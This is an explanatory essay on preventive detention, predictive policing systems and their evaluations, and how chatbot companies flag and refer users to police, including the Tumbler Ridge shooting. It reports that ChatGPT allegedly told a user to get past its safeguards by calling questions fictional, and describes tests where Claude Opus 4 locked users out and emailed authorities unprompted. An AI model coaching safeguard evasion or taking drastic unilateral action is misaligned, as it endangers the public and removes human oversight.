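She also warns that the word "pre-crime" makes it seem natural to speak of a crime that may never happen. She shares Smilansky's objection to prepunishment and adds that it violates the presumption of innocence. Rehnquist would have agreed about punishment, but he denied that Salerno's detention was punishment. A critic of preventive detention therefore must show either that the detention is punishment, as the European judges held in M.'s case, or that innocent people have a right not to be confined even for other people's safety.

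### The case for prevention

Quarantine is a problem for anyone who claims that second right without exceptions. A traveller with a deadly infection has done nothing wrong, but most people think health officials may confine her for a few weeks. If the state may confine someone who cannot help being dangerous, it seems odd to forbid it to confine someone who intends to hurt people. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, who like Ferri doubts that people have the free will needed to deserve punishment, bases his account of criminal justice on this comparison. He draws gentler conclusions than the positivists did. He argues that the state may restrict a dangerous person only as much as safety requires, and must treat him well and try to help him recover.

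Predictions of violence are much less reliable than laboratory tests for infection. Also, unlike an infectious traveller, who cannot choose to stop being infectious, a man who plans an attack still has what Duff calls a chance to repent. That chance is a good reason to begin with a warning or a visit, but a much weaker one if he has already ignored several warnings and the person he threatens lives next door.

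Quarantine also has a natural end, because officials release the traveller when she is no longer infectious. Hendricks and the IPP prisoners had to wait for someone to predict that they would behave well for years to come. A fairer comparison would be a quarantine that lasted until a doctor was willing to vouch for the patient's future health.

Williams's argument that the state should compensate the people in Dick's camp also applies to quarantine. When a government takes someone's land to build a road, it pays the owner, because one person should not bear the whole burden of something that benefits everybody. A detainee loses his freedom for the safety of others, and some of those detained would never have hurt anyone. Nobody can tell which ones, so the state would have to compensate them all.

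Many voters would resent paying a man like Hendricks. The conditions Germany's Constitutional Court demanded in 2011 may be a more acceptable form of compensation, since they give detainees a better life than prisoners have without paying them. But payment would give governments a reason to detain fewer people and review their cases sooner. A letter published by the UK Parliament in 2025 reported only 154 first releases of IPP prisoners in the previous year. If the Treasury had owed each prisoner a daily sum from the end of his minimum term, ministers would probably have found places on those courses much earlier.

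## How predictive policing systems work and what evaluations found

Courts assessed how dangerous Hendricks and M. were only after both had committed serious crimes. Police departments make far more predictions, with smaller consequences, when they decide which streets to patrol and which people to visit at home. In the late 2000s William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on software to make such predictions. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) divides the resulting systems into two types. Place-based systems forecast where and when crimes will occur, and person-based systems forecast who will commit crimes or become a victim.

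A mistaken forecast about a place may waste a patrol or bring a whole block more police attention than it needs, while one about a person puts that person under suspicion, and they may never find out why.

### A forecast borrowed from earthquakes

PredPol, the best-known place-based system, uses a model that seismologists developed for aftershocks. An earthquake makes further earthquakes nearby more likely for a while. Burglary follows a similar pattern, because a burglar who has succeeded on one street often tries it again. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and calculate a crime rate for each box:

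λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the number of crimes per day that the model expects in the box at time t.
- μ is the background rate, the usual level of crime in that box, which the software estimates from the past 365 days.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the box, and Σ means that the formula adds one term for each of them.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.
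- ω controls how quickly the effect of a crime fades.

Statisticians call this a self-exciting point process, because each event raises the chance of more.

Suppose a quiet street has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or one every 50 days. Let θ be 0.2 and ω be 0.1. When someone burgles a house there, the formula adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the rate doubles to 0.04. A busier street with a background rate of 0.03 and no recent burglaries now ranks below the quiet one. The effect fades, and after a week the two streets are level. After a month, the quiet street's rate has fallen to 0.021.

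The burglary raises the forecast for neighbours in the same box, which is about the size of a city block. In this version of the formula, it does not change the forecast for a house just across the boundary. The formula uses no information about the people who live in the box. A high rank does not mean that a burglary is likely, since at a rate of 0.04 the police should expect no burglary on 24 days out of 25.

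### Trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Plainfield

Mohler and colleagues tested the model in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a police analyst separately chose 20 boxes for each shift. A random draw decided which map the officers received, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They patrolled the boxes whenever they had time. The trial had 510 test days, counting each division's days separately.

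The algorithm's boxes contained 4.2 per cent of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars on the days when officers used its maps, compared with 2.2 per cent for the analysts' boxes on the days when officers used theirs. Both did better than chance, since the boxes covered only 0.4 to 1.3 per cent of each division's land, but more than 95 per cent of these crimes happened outside them.

Mohler and colleagues also estimated that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4 per cent, or 4.3 crimes per division each week. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide, because the estimate comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time. The researchers randomly assigned the maps, but not the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they were not answering calls, so a day with many crimes could have left them less time for patrols. That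 would make patrols look more effective than they were.

Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had founded the company that sold PredPol. They conceded in a later article that the trial could not show that the algorithm had prevented more crime than the analysts. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) put the reduction in crime from the analysts' predictions at 3.5 per cent and said the estimates for the analysts and the algorithm were too imprecise to tell apart.

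The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana. In 2012 three police districts there used predictions of property crime, while three others carried on as usual (National Institute of Justice, 2014). The software made new predictions each month from data that included past property crimes and juvenile arrests (CEBCP, *Micro Places*). *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell further in the districts with predictions. The abstract in the US justice department's NCJRS library (2014) gives low statistical power as one possible reason. With only six districts, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

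Patrols make it harder to tell whether a prediction was right. If an officer visits a box and no crime occurs, the prediction may have been wrong or the officer may have prevented the crime. In one Los Angeles division, Mohler and colleagues avoided this problem by also scoring each set of boxes on days when officers did not receive it. The algorithm's boxes then contained 4.7 per cent of the crimes, and the analyst's 2.1 per cent. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, was able to make a similar check in Plainfield, New Jersey, because the police there had bought PredPol, which its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021, but hardly ever used it to direct patrols.

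In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the reporters Sankin and Mattu compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crime reports, leaving out the few predicted locations that officers had visited. They counted a prediction as correct if a reported crime matched the predicted type, place and shift. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate of under half a per cent. For burglary the rate was 0.1 per cent.

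These figures make the software look worse than it was, because it made 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one crime a day of the relevant types. Even if each of the 336 such crimes had fallen in exactly one predicted box, the success rate would have been only 1.4 per cent. The share of crimes that the software anticipated is a more informative measure. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that it anticipated 34 of the 336, or 10 per cent. That is still not very useful to a police department, which would have received about 700 predictions for each crime anticipated.

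Officers may also have already known most of what the software predicted. In a thesis quoted by The Markup, Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that her officers felt their own experience led them to similar predictions. Elgin had stopped using the software. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Geolitica announced that it would close at the end of 2023. Another company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product.

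### When patrols produce the records

The model learns from police crime records, which depend partly on where officers go. An officer who patrols a street may see a drug sale that nobody would have reported. If the software recommends more patrols there because of that sale, the next officer may see another. The police then record more and more crimes on that street, even if people sell just as many drugs elsewhere.

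Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this feedback loop with data from Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived, and found them spread fairly evenly across the city. Two areas where most residents were poor and not white had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime. It would have targeted Black residents for patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

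In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that officers would discover 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those discoveries back into the algorithm. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted areas kept growing. Because the 20 per cent figure was assumed, the simulation shows how a feedback loop could develop but not how strong it would be in practice.

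*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback loop mathematically. Its model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of red and black balls. Each morning someone draws a ball and puts it back. The officer goes to neighbourhood A if the ball is red and to B if it is black. If he discovers a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

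If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn does not reliably divide patrols equally between them. The long-run split depends on the balls it started with and on luck in the early draws. If an officer has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, though a fair division would send only slightly more than half there. With rates this close, the process would take far longer than any police department will exist. But Ensign and colleagues also ran a version in which old records gradually disappear, as they do in PredPol. They used estimated rates of drug use from two parts of Oakland, where the area with more drug use should have received 57 per cent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share approached 100 per cent.

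PredPol's defenders reply that the company does not use this kind of data. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said in 2016 that it left out drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Burglary victims, by contrast, usually call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh, also distinguishes drug arrests from crimes that victims report.

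The urn model largely supports this reply. Ensign and colleagues added reports from residents, which put balls in the urn for both neighbourhoods wherever the officer goes. They concluded that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. If reports and discoveries count equally, their formula gives the busier part of Oakland about 60 per cent of patrols instead of nearly all of them, which is only three percentage points above its fair share.

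This result assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally often. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* from HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, Lum and Isaac answer that reporting also varies between neighbourhoods. A simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues found that a model trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where people seldom called the police. This problem differs from the feedback loop because those districts may keep receiving too little protection even if the error never grows.

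Ensign and colleagues also proposed a remedy for the loop. If officers spend 90 per cent of their time in one neighbourhood and 10 per cent in another, the software should randomly discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in the first and 10 per cent of those they discover in the second. In their simulations this brought the patrols close to the correct division, but the method would not correct for unreported crimes.

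Brantingham and colleagues looked for bias in the arrests from the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in their racial make-up between days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analysts' maps. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, but more crime occurred there, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher. The comparison is reassuring for a city that already uses analysts, but it can't show that either method was fair, because the analysts also worked from police records and might have shared the algorithm's bias.

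Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results for Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps over 300 simulated days and found feedback loops in both. PredPol was more accurate in most scenarios and usually treated Black and white neighbourhoods more equally, although its bias grew faster. In some scenarios the bias sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. Critics who want a department to give up PredPol should propose an alternative, since hot-spot maps can also create feedback loops.

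### Lists of people

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, and warned him not to commit further crimes. According to Lum and Isaac, he had no record of violence and no recent contact with the police. He was on a "heat list" of about 400 people whom an algorithm had linked to future violence.

The official name was the Strategic Subject List. The first version relied heavily on social ties, searching for people whom police had arrested alongside a future homicide victim or that victim's associates. Later versions gave hundreds of thousands of people a score of up to 500. The inputs included a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence, weapons or drugs, and how often they had been shot or assaulted. Being a victim could therefore raise a person's score. That makes sense if the purpose is to offer protection, but much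 less if an officer reads the score as a sign of guilt.

The three RAND researchers who had evaluated Shreveport published a study of the first list in 2016. They compared the 426 people on it with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no more likely to become victims of a shooting, but the police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the department had claimed the list would identify victims.

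The arrests do not show that the list correctly identified future gunmen, because detectives may have used it to find suspects after a shooting, as the RAND researchers suggested. If so, the list helped produce the arrests that seemed to confirm it, as patrols produced the drug records in the Oakland simulation. McDaniel later told The Verge, a technology news site, that police visits had made his neighbours suspect him of being an informer, and that he had been shot twice as a result. Chicago stopped using the list in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general criticised its unreliable scores and its use of arrests that had never led to a conviction.

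From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a points system to identify people it expected to keep offending. A 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation found that people received points for arrests even when prosecutors had dropped the charges, and sometimes just for being suspects. Deputies repeatedly went to the homes of people the system identified, often at night, questioned their relatives and wrote tickets for things like overgrown grass. A former deputy said he was ordered to make people's lives miserable until they moved or sued. The office kept a separate list of schoolchildren it thought might become criminals, based partly on their grades and on whether anyone had abused them.

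The sheriff's office called this crime prevention, and some visits may have been sincere offers of help. But a ticket for long grass does not prevent a burglary, and it penalises someone for what the police expect him to do. Such tickets brought Pasco closer to prepunishment than Chicago. Four residents sued, and in December 2024 the office, which had already abandoned the programme, settled for $105,000 and admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights.

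Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor Uyghurs and other Muslims. People flagged by the system could end up in a camp. Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials use to report to the platform and reverse-engineered it for a study published in 2019. The app prompted officials to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided the front door or seldom spoke to their neighbours. It also marked dozens of common internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

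In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, and concluded that the platform had flagged most of them for lawful, non-violent behaviour. Many of the rules in the app were simple conditions with no statistical forecast behind them, so the term "predictive policing" may overstate what the system did. Officials could treat unapproved behaviour, such as using WhatsApp, as dangerous in itself, without evidence that people who did it committed more crimes. The Soviet boards that exiled the "socially dangerous" worked in a similar way. The Xinjiang authorities sent people to camps before any crime, as in Dick's story, and punished disloyalty, as in Orwell's.

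### Newer projects and the European ban

Statewatch, a civil liberties group, revealed in April 2025 that Britain's Ministry of Justice had been working on a "homicide prediction project". Researchers were using police and government records to look for characteristics that raise the risk that someone will kill. The documents Statewatch obtained listed data on mental health, addiction and self-harm among the possible predictors. The data also appeared to cover people without convictions, though the ministry denied this. The ministry, which had renamed the project "sharing data to improve risk assessment", said it was for research only.

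Officials hoped to improve the assessments that probation officers already make of convicted offenders, a more modest aim than finding future murderers in the general population. But a person who has sought help for self-harm could reasonably object to the state using that as a sign that they might kill, even in a study that leads to no action against them.

The European Union has banned some predictions of this kind. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on personality traits. The Act's preamble cites the presumption of innocence and says that people should be judged on "their actual behaviour". It lists nationality, debts and number of children among the characteristics that cannot support a prediction by themselves.

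The ban exempts systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. It also generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, so a European police force could still use something like PredPol. Because of the word "solely", a police force could add a few facts about past conduct to a profile and claim that the ban no longer applied. Courts will have to decide how much those facts must contribute to the prediction.

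Britain is outside the EU, and its police still forecast crime by location. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a model that West Midlands Police use to predict knife crime, and warns that arrests are a poor measure of offending. Officers who stop and search more people in one area will find more knives there, so this model is more prone to a feedback loop than a model that predicts burglary.

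The US Border Patrol has used predictive policing on drivers. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation published by PBS in November 2025, describes cameras that record number plates and an algorithm that flags vehicles based on their routes. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reported that special Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity. Local officers then pull over people whom nobody suspects of a particular crime.

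The driver may never learn about the analysis, whereas McDaniel found out that he was on a list. In one case the officer gave an obstructed number plate as the reason for the stop. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that the government need not tell the officer why it flagged someone. A driver who believes the police stopped him over a number plate has no reason to challenge the prediction, and a court is unlikely to examine it.

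PredPol used the times and places of earlier crimes, Chicago used arrests and injuries, and the Border Patrol uses routes and payments. None of these systems needed anyone to say what he intended to do. McDaniel had never said he would shoot anyone, so keeping quiet could not have prevented the commander's visit. The analyst in Florida, by contrast, had told ChatGPT whom he would kill and by when. OpenAI's reviewers might still have misjudged whether he meant it, but they were judging his own words rather than his resemblance to other people the police had arrested.

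## How a chatbot conversation becomes a police report

In August 2025, and at greater length in April 2026, OpenAI described how a user's words reach its reviewers and, in a few cases, the police. Between those dates, a user whose account it had closed carried out a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and the company changed its rules on when to call the police.

### From a flag to a referral

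Suppose Owen types his plan to stab Ruth into ChatGPT instead of his diary. Software scans it first. OpenAI uses classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as harmless or threatening, and reasoning models, which can work through a longer passage. It also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known material. Hash-matching can recognise a copy of a known illegal image but not a plan Owen has just made up.

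The software may miss the plan if Owen spreads it over several chats, asking about knives on Monday and about Ruth's street on Wednesday. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only from a pattern across conversations. In a later post, it described short safety summaries that carry warning signs from earlier chats into new ones. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. But they are meant to make ChatGPT's replies safer, not to select users for staff to review.

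A correct flag can also come too late. Mother Jones (2026), a US magazine, describes the chat logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. He had asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest and what happens to school shooters in court. About three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun, and ChatGPT explained. No reviewer could have read that message and reached the police in time, so any useful warning would have had to come from his earlier messages. OpenAI has said it identified the account after learning of the attack.

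Some conversations may never reach the software. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through accounts that their employers pay for, and the terms of those accounts largely prevent AI companies from accessing the content. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but someone who works in the industry told Mother Jones that they are "often just a total blind spot". One specialist the magazine interviewed had handled half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence at work.

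If the software flags Owen's conversation, trained staff read it. They can see the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any pattern in his behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, treat it as low priority, decide that he has broken the company's rules or pass the case to others for closer study. They probably know only what he has done on the platform, so they can't tell whether he owns a knife or has ever hurt anyone. Police forces and schools often give this kind of judgment to a threat assessment team, whose mental health and law enforcement specialists can also talk to relatives, teachers and colleagues.

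In August 2025 OpenAI called its reviewers "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Sarah, a former reviewer, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. A backlog is a particular problem because reviewers have to decide whether somebody is about to become violent, and the answer may change while the case waits.

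If the reviewers decide Owen has broken the rules seriously enough, OpenAI closes his account, though he can appeal. It also tries to close any other accounts he has and stop him from opening new ones. Most cases that lead to any action go no further than this. A ban stops ChatGPT from helping him, but it also means OpenAI no longer sees what he is planning.

OpenAI investigates a smaller number of cases in more depth. Staff rate the overall risk using "structured criteria", which the company did not list in its post. They consult mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. In August 2025 it had said only that it "may" do so.

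The August policy also ruled out referring people who were a danger only to themselves, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. This protects a user who confides suicidal thoughts from an unwanted police visit. But many mass shooters are suicidal, so a reviewer may have to decide whether a suicidal user is also a danger to others.

The police then depend on what the company sends them. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer who allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer says investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not see whether he had raised the subject himself or was following the chatbot's lead.

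The chatbot's replies can matter a great deal. In a lawsuit over Google's chatbot, Gemini, a family alleges that it sent a man on delusional missions, including one in which he went armed to the area around Miami's airport. Anyone who read only the man's messages would have learned how dangerous he was, but not that the chatbot had allegedly given him the idea.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Managers decided against it, and the company closed the account without telling anyone outside. OpenAI later said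 the case had not met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", as quoted by The Standard.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school and injured about two dozen other people there before killing herself.

Officials from British Columbia met OpenAI the next day. They say the company did not mention the flagged account and did not ask until 12 February to be put in touch with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (from Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*). It then gave the police the information it had, including a second ChatGPT account that Van Rootselaar had opened after the ban. OpenAI says it discovered this account only after the shooting.

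In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. He said an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" the community had suffered (Fortune, 2026). David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

People still disagree about who made the decision in June 2025. Survivors who sued OpenAI in September 2026 say its investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes one complaint that alleges the overruling "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, the executive in charge of the investigators,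 called it "absolutely false" that the head of that department, Chris Lehane, was involved. He also denied that public relations played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, he did not deny that investigators had recommended a referral.

The police already knew about Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire under the influence of hallucinogenic mushrooms. At some point they had also taken guns from the house and later returned them, though she used other weapons in the attack. She had been hospitalized against her will, had thought about suicide and had left school several years earlier. She spent much of her time online on violent and extremist material.

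A referral might have changed nothing, since the RCMP had already dealt with her and given the guns back. But an officer who knew about the fire and the guns would have had more reason to take the chats seriously than anyone at OpenAI, which didn't know her history. The police knew at least part of it, but only OpenAI could see what she had typed, so a referral was the only way to put the two together. If she had posted the same things on social media, a classmate might have noticed and told someone.

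Neither the RCMP nor OpenAI has published the chats. In September 2026, Mother Jones printed what it said were extracts, without disclosing their source. According to the summary of the article in The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026), OpenAI had closed her first account because she asked about mass killings at a famous shopping mall. On her second account, ChatGPT allegedly advised her that she could get round its safeguards by calling her questions fictional. After she added the word "hypothetically", it told her how deadly a shotgun would be in a classroom. OpenAI did not respond to questions about the article. In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) described another media report that ChatGPT had also joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the shooting.

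If the September extracts are genuine, the decision not to make a referral looks worse in one way, because Van Rootselaar had named a real place. The extracts would also show that a named target can be of little use, since a warning about the mall would have identified her but not the building she attacked. The warning would have been useful mainly if the police had used it to find out more about her, and much less so if they had only told the mall to be careful.

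The second account raises a question about OpenAI's detection, separate from the one about its threshold. The company had judged this user dangerous enough to ban, but did not notice when she came back. A threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people often get around a ban and carry on. A Canadian law enforcement source thought the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's own risk by sending her to another chatbot.

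### A looser threshold

On 26 February 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, told Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, in a letter that the company had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. This implies that staff had previously looked for all or most of those details. Under the new rules, she said, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025. The company also promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

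OpenAI has worded the threshold differently each time it has described it:

| Source | What the staff must find |
|---|---|
| Policy of August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| Statement after the shooting, about June 2025 | a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others" |
| Letter of 26 February 2026 | "potential risk of imminent violence", even without a target, means or timing |
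| Post of April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |

The difference between "or" and "and" matters. If a credible plan was enough, the managers must have thought in June 2025 that Van Rootselaar didn't have one. If the danger also had to be imminent, they could have believed everything she wrote and still not called the police. The attack came eight months later, so they would have been right that it was not imminent.

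Yet the published threshold still includes the word "imminent", and O'Leary says the same account would now meet it. So either the staff now read the word more loosely, or they now judge the danger in those chats to have been more immediate, and an outsider can't tell which.

There is a good argument for dropping the imminence requirement altogether. Lawyers insist on imminence when the state wants to use force because it gives people time to change their minds, but referring someone to the police is not the same as arresting him. If a company waits until someone is about to attack, the police can do little except stop him by force. Several months earlier, they could have sent an officer to talk to him, which Duff would allow, or found him a doctor.

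The looser criteria make such early reports more likely. Under the old criteria, Owen could have avoided a referral by never mentioning Friday. The Florida analyst would have met either standard because he had given all three details. The change affects users like Van Rootselaar, whose messages are alarming but leave out some of those details.

OpenAI gives up a test that two people could apply in the same way, since a second reviewer can check whether a conversation names a victim. Whether a user poses a "potential risk" is much more a matter of opinion. A novelist working on a murder scene, or a man raging about his former wife, had some protection when reviewers needed a detailed plan. Now a referral depends more on the reviewer's judgment of what sort of person the user is, which makes it a little more like Chicago's heat list.

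The harm done by a mistaken referral depends on the police who receive it. Officers may have an awkward conversation on the doorstep, or they may arrive armed at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI gave the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause as one reason for caution. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police have often responded badly to the reports. But a threat assessment specialist in US law enforcement warned that people who worry about wrongly reporting someone "talk themselves out of it", even after they have written down their concerns.

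### Two hundred referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a little more than two a day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in the spring, so that is roughly one referral for every four million users.

The company gave almost no other details. As Rijo points out, it did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a particular victim or how many led to an arrest. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so we can't tell what effect the looser threshold has had. If OpenAI made 180 referrals in the third quarter of 2025, the new criteria changed very little, but if it made 20, they have led it to report many people whom it would previously only have banned.

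OpenAI also wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to news stories about two cases, including that of the Brazilian farmer. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet, so they must have detained him in June, and his case cannot be one of the 200. It shows that a referral can lead to an arrest on another continent, but not yet that he would have hurt anyone.

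OpenAI plans to publish its first six-monthly safety report, covering July to December 2026, in early 2027. The company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" but has not committed to particular figures. The most useful figure would be the number of referrals in which the police found no real danger. OpenAI may not have that number, because the police would have to tell the company the outcome of each case.

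The October post also announced ways to intervene without the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

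Ending a chat is mild and takes effect at once, and it would have been the only response fast enough at Florida State University. Because the user loses only a conversation, nobody has to judge whether he will really attack anyone. But like a ban, it can leave reviewers with less to read, because a user who notices that ChatGPT stops whenever he mentions his plan can rephrase it or go elsewhere.

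### When the police ask first

Sometimes the police already suspect someone and ask OpenAI for that person's data. OpenAI will answer such a request only if it comes through a valid legal process, such as a warrant, or if the company believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts between January and June 2026, 620 requests for only other data, such as a name or an email address, and 28 emergency requests. These figures count requests that governments made to OpenAI, although people sometimes cite such figures as evidence of how often OpenAI reports its users. One case can involve both a report and a request. At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI approached the RCMP after the shooting, and the RCMP says it then used "all available legal processes" to get information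 from online platforms.

Far more reports concern child abuse. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, about 700 a day. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and hash-matching can identify known images without anyone guessing what a user intends. Referrals for planned violence are voluntary in the United States, and deciding whether to make one depends almost entirely on guessing the user's intent.

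### Anthropic, Google and chatbots without a company

Anthropic's practice is visible mainly through individual cases. The woman in Florida allegedly named a target (the sheriff's office) and a means (her new gun), but no time. A rule that required all three details would not have covered her messages, but Anthropic told the police anyway. One case can't establish a general threshold, but it suggests that the company doesn't require a complete plan either.

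Google's general privacy policy lets it share users' information if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to protect the public from harm. Gemini users can learn from the policy that Google may report them, but not when it will. ChatGPT users can read that the risk must be imminent and credible.

Specialists told Mother Jones that they had seen urgent threat cases involving chatbots other than ChatGPT, but would not say which ones. A person familiar with OpenAI's safety work said that what triggers a referral can vary with each country's law. The same message might therefore lead to a police visit in one country and only a ban in another.

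Someone can download a model and run it on his own computer, where no company reads what he types. This limits what any referral threshold can achieve, because a careful planner can avoid company monitoring altogether. The people whom companies report will therefore tend to be impulsive, unwell or unaware that anybody might be reading.

### When the chatbot makes the report itself

In all of these cases a company, not the chatbot, contacted the police. Anthropic has also tested what a model might do by itself. In May 2025 it published safety tests in which testers placed Claude Opus 4 in invented workplaces where people were doing something seriously wrong. They gave it tools such as email and told it to take initiative or act boldly. Under those conditions it often locked users out of computer systems, or sent evidence to journalists and law enforcement. In one test it wrote to US regulators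 about faked data from a drug trial.

Claude reported wrongdoing in these tests only in artificial situations, with unusual instructions and with tools that a person chatting on a website would not normally give it. News of the tests nevertheless led many people to think that it would report ordinary users to the police. The tests also mostly involved things people had already done, such as faking trial data, while OpenAI's reviewers are trying to judge what a user will do next.

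The results were still worrying, because nobody checked the model's conclusions before it sent the emails. OpenAI's reviewers may know little about a user, but they can wait, read more and ask a colleague. A model that misunderstands a set of documents, or is deliberately given false ones, could accuse an innocent person within seconds.

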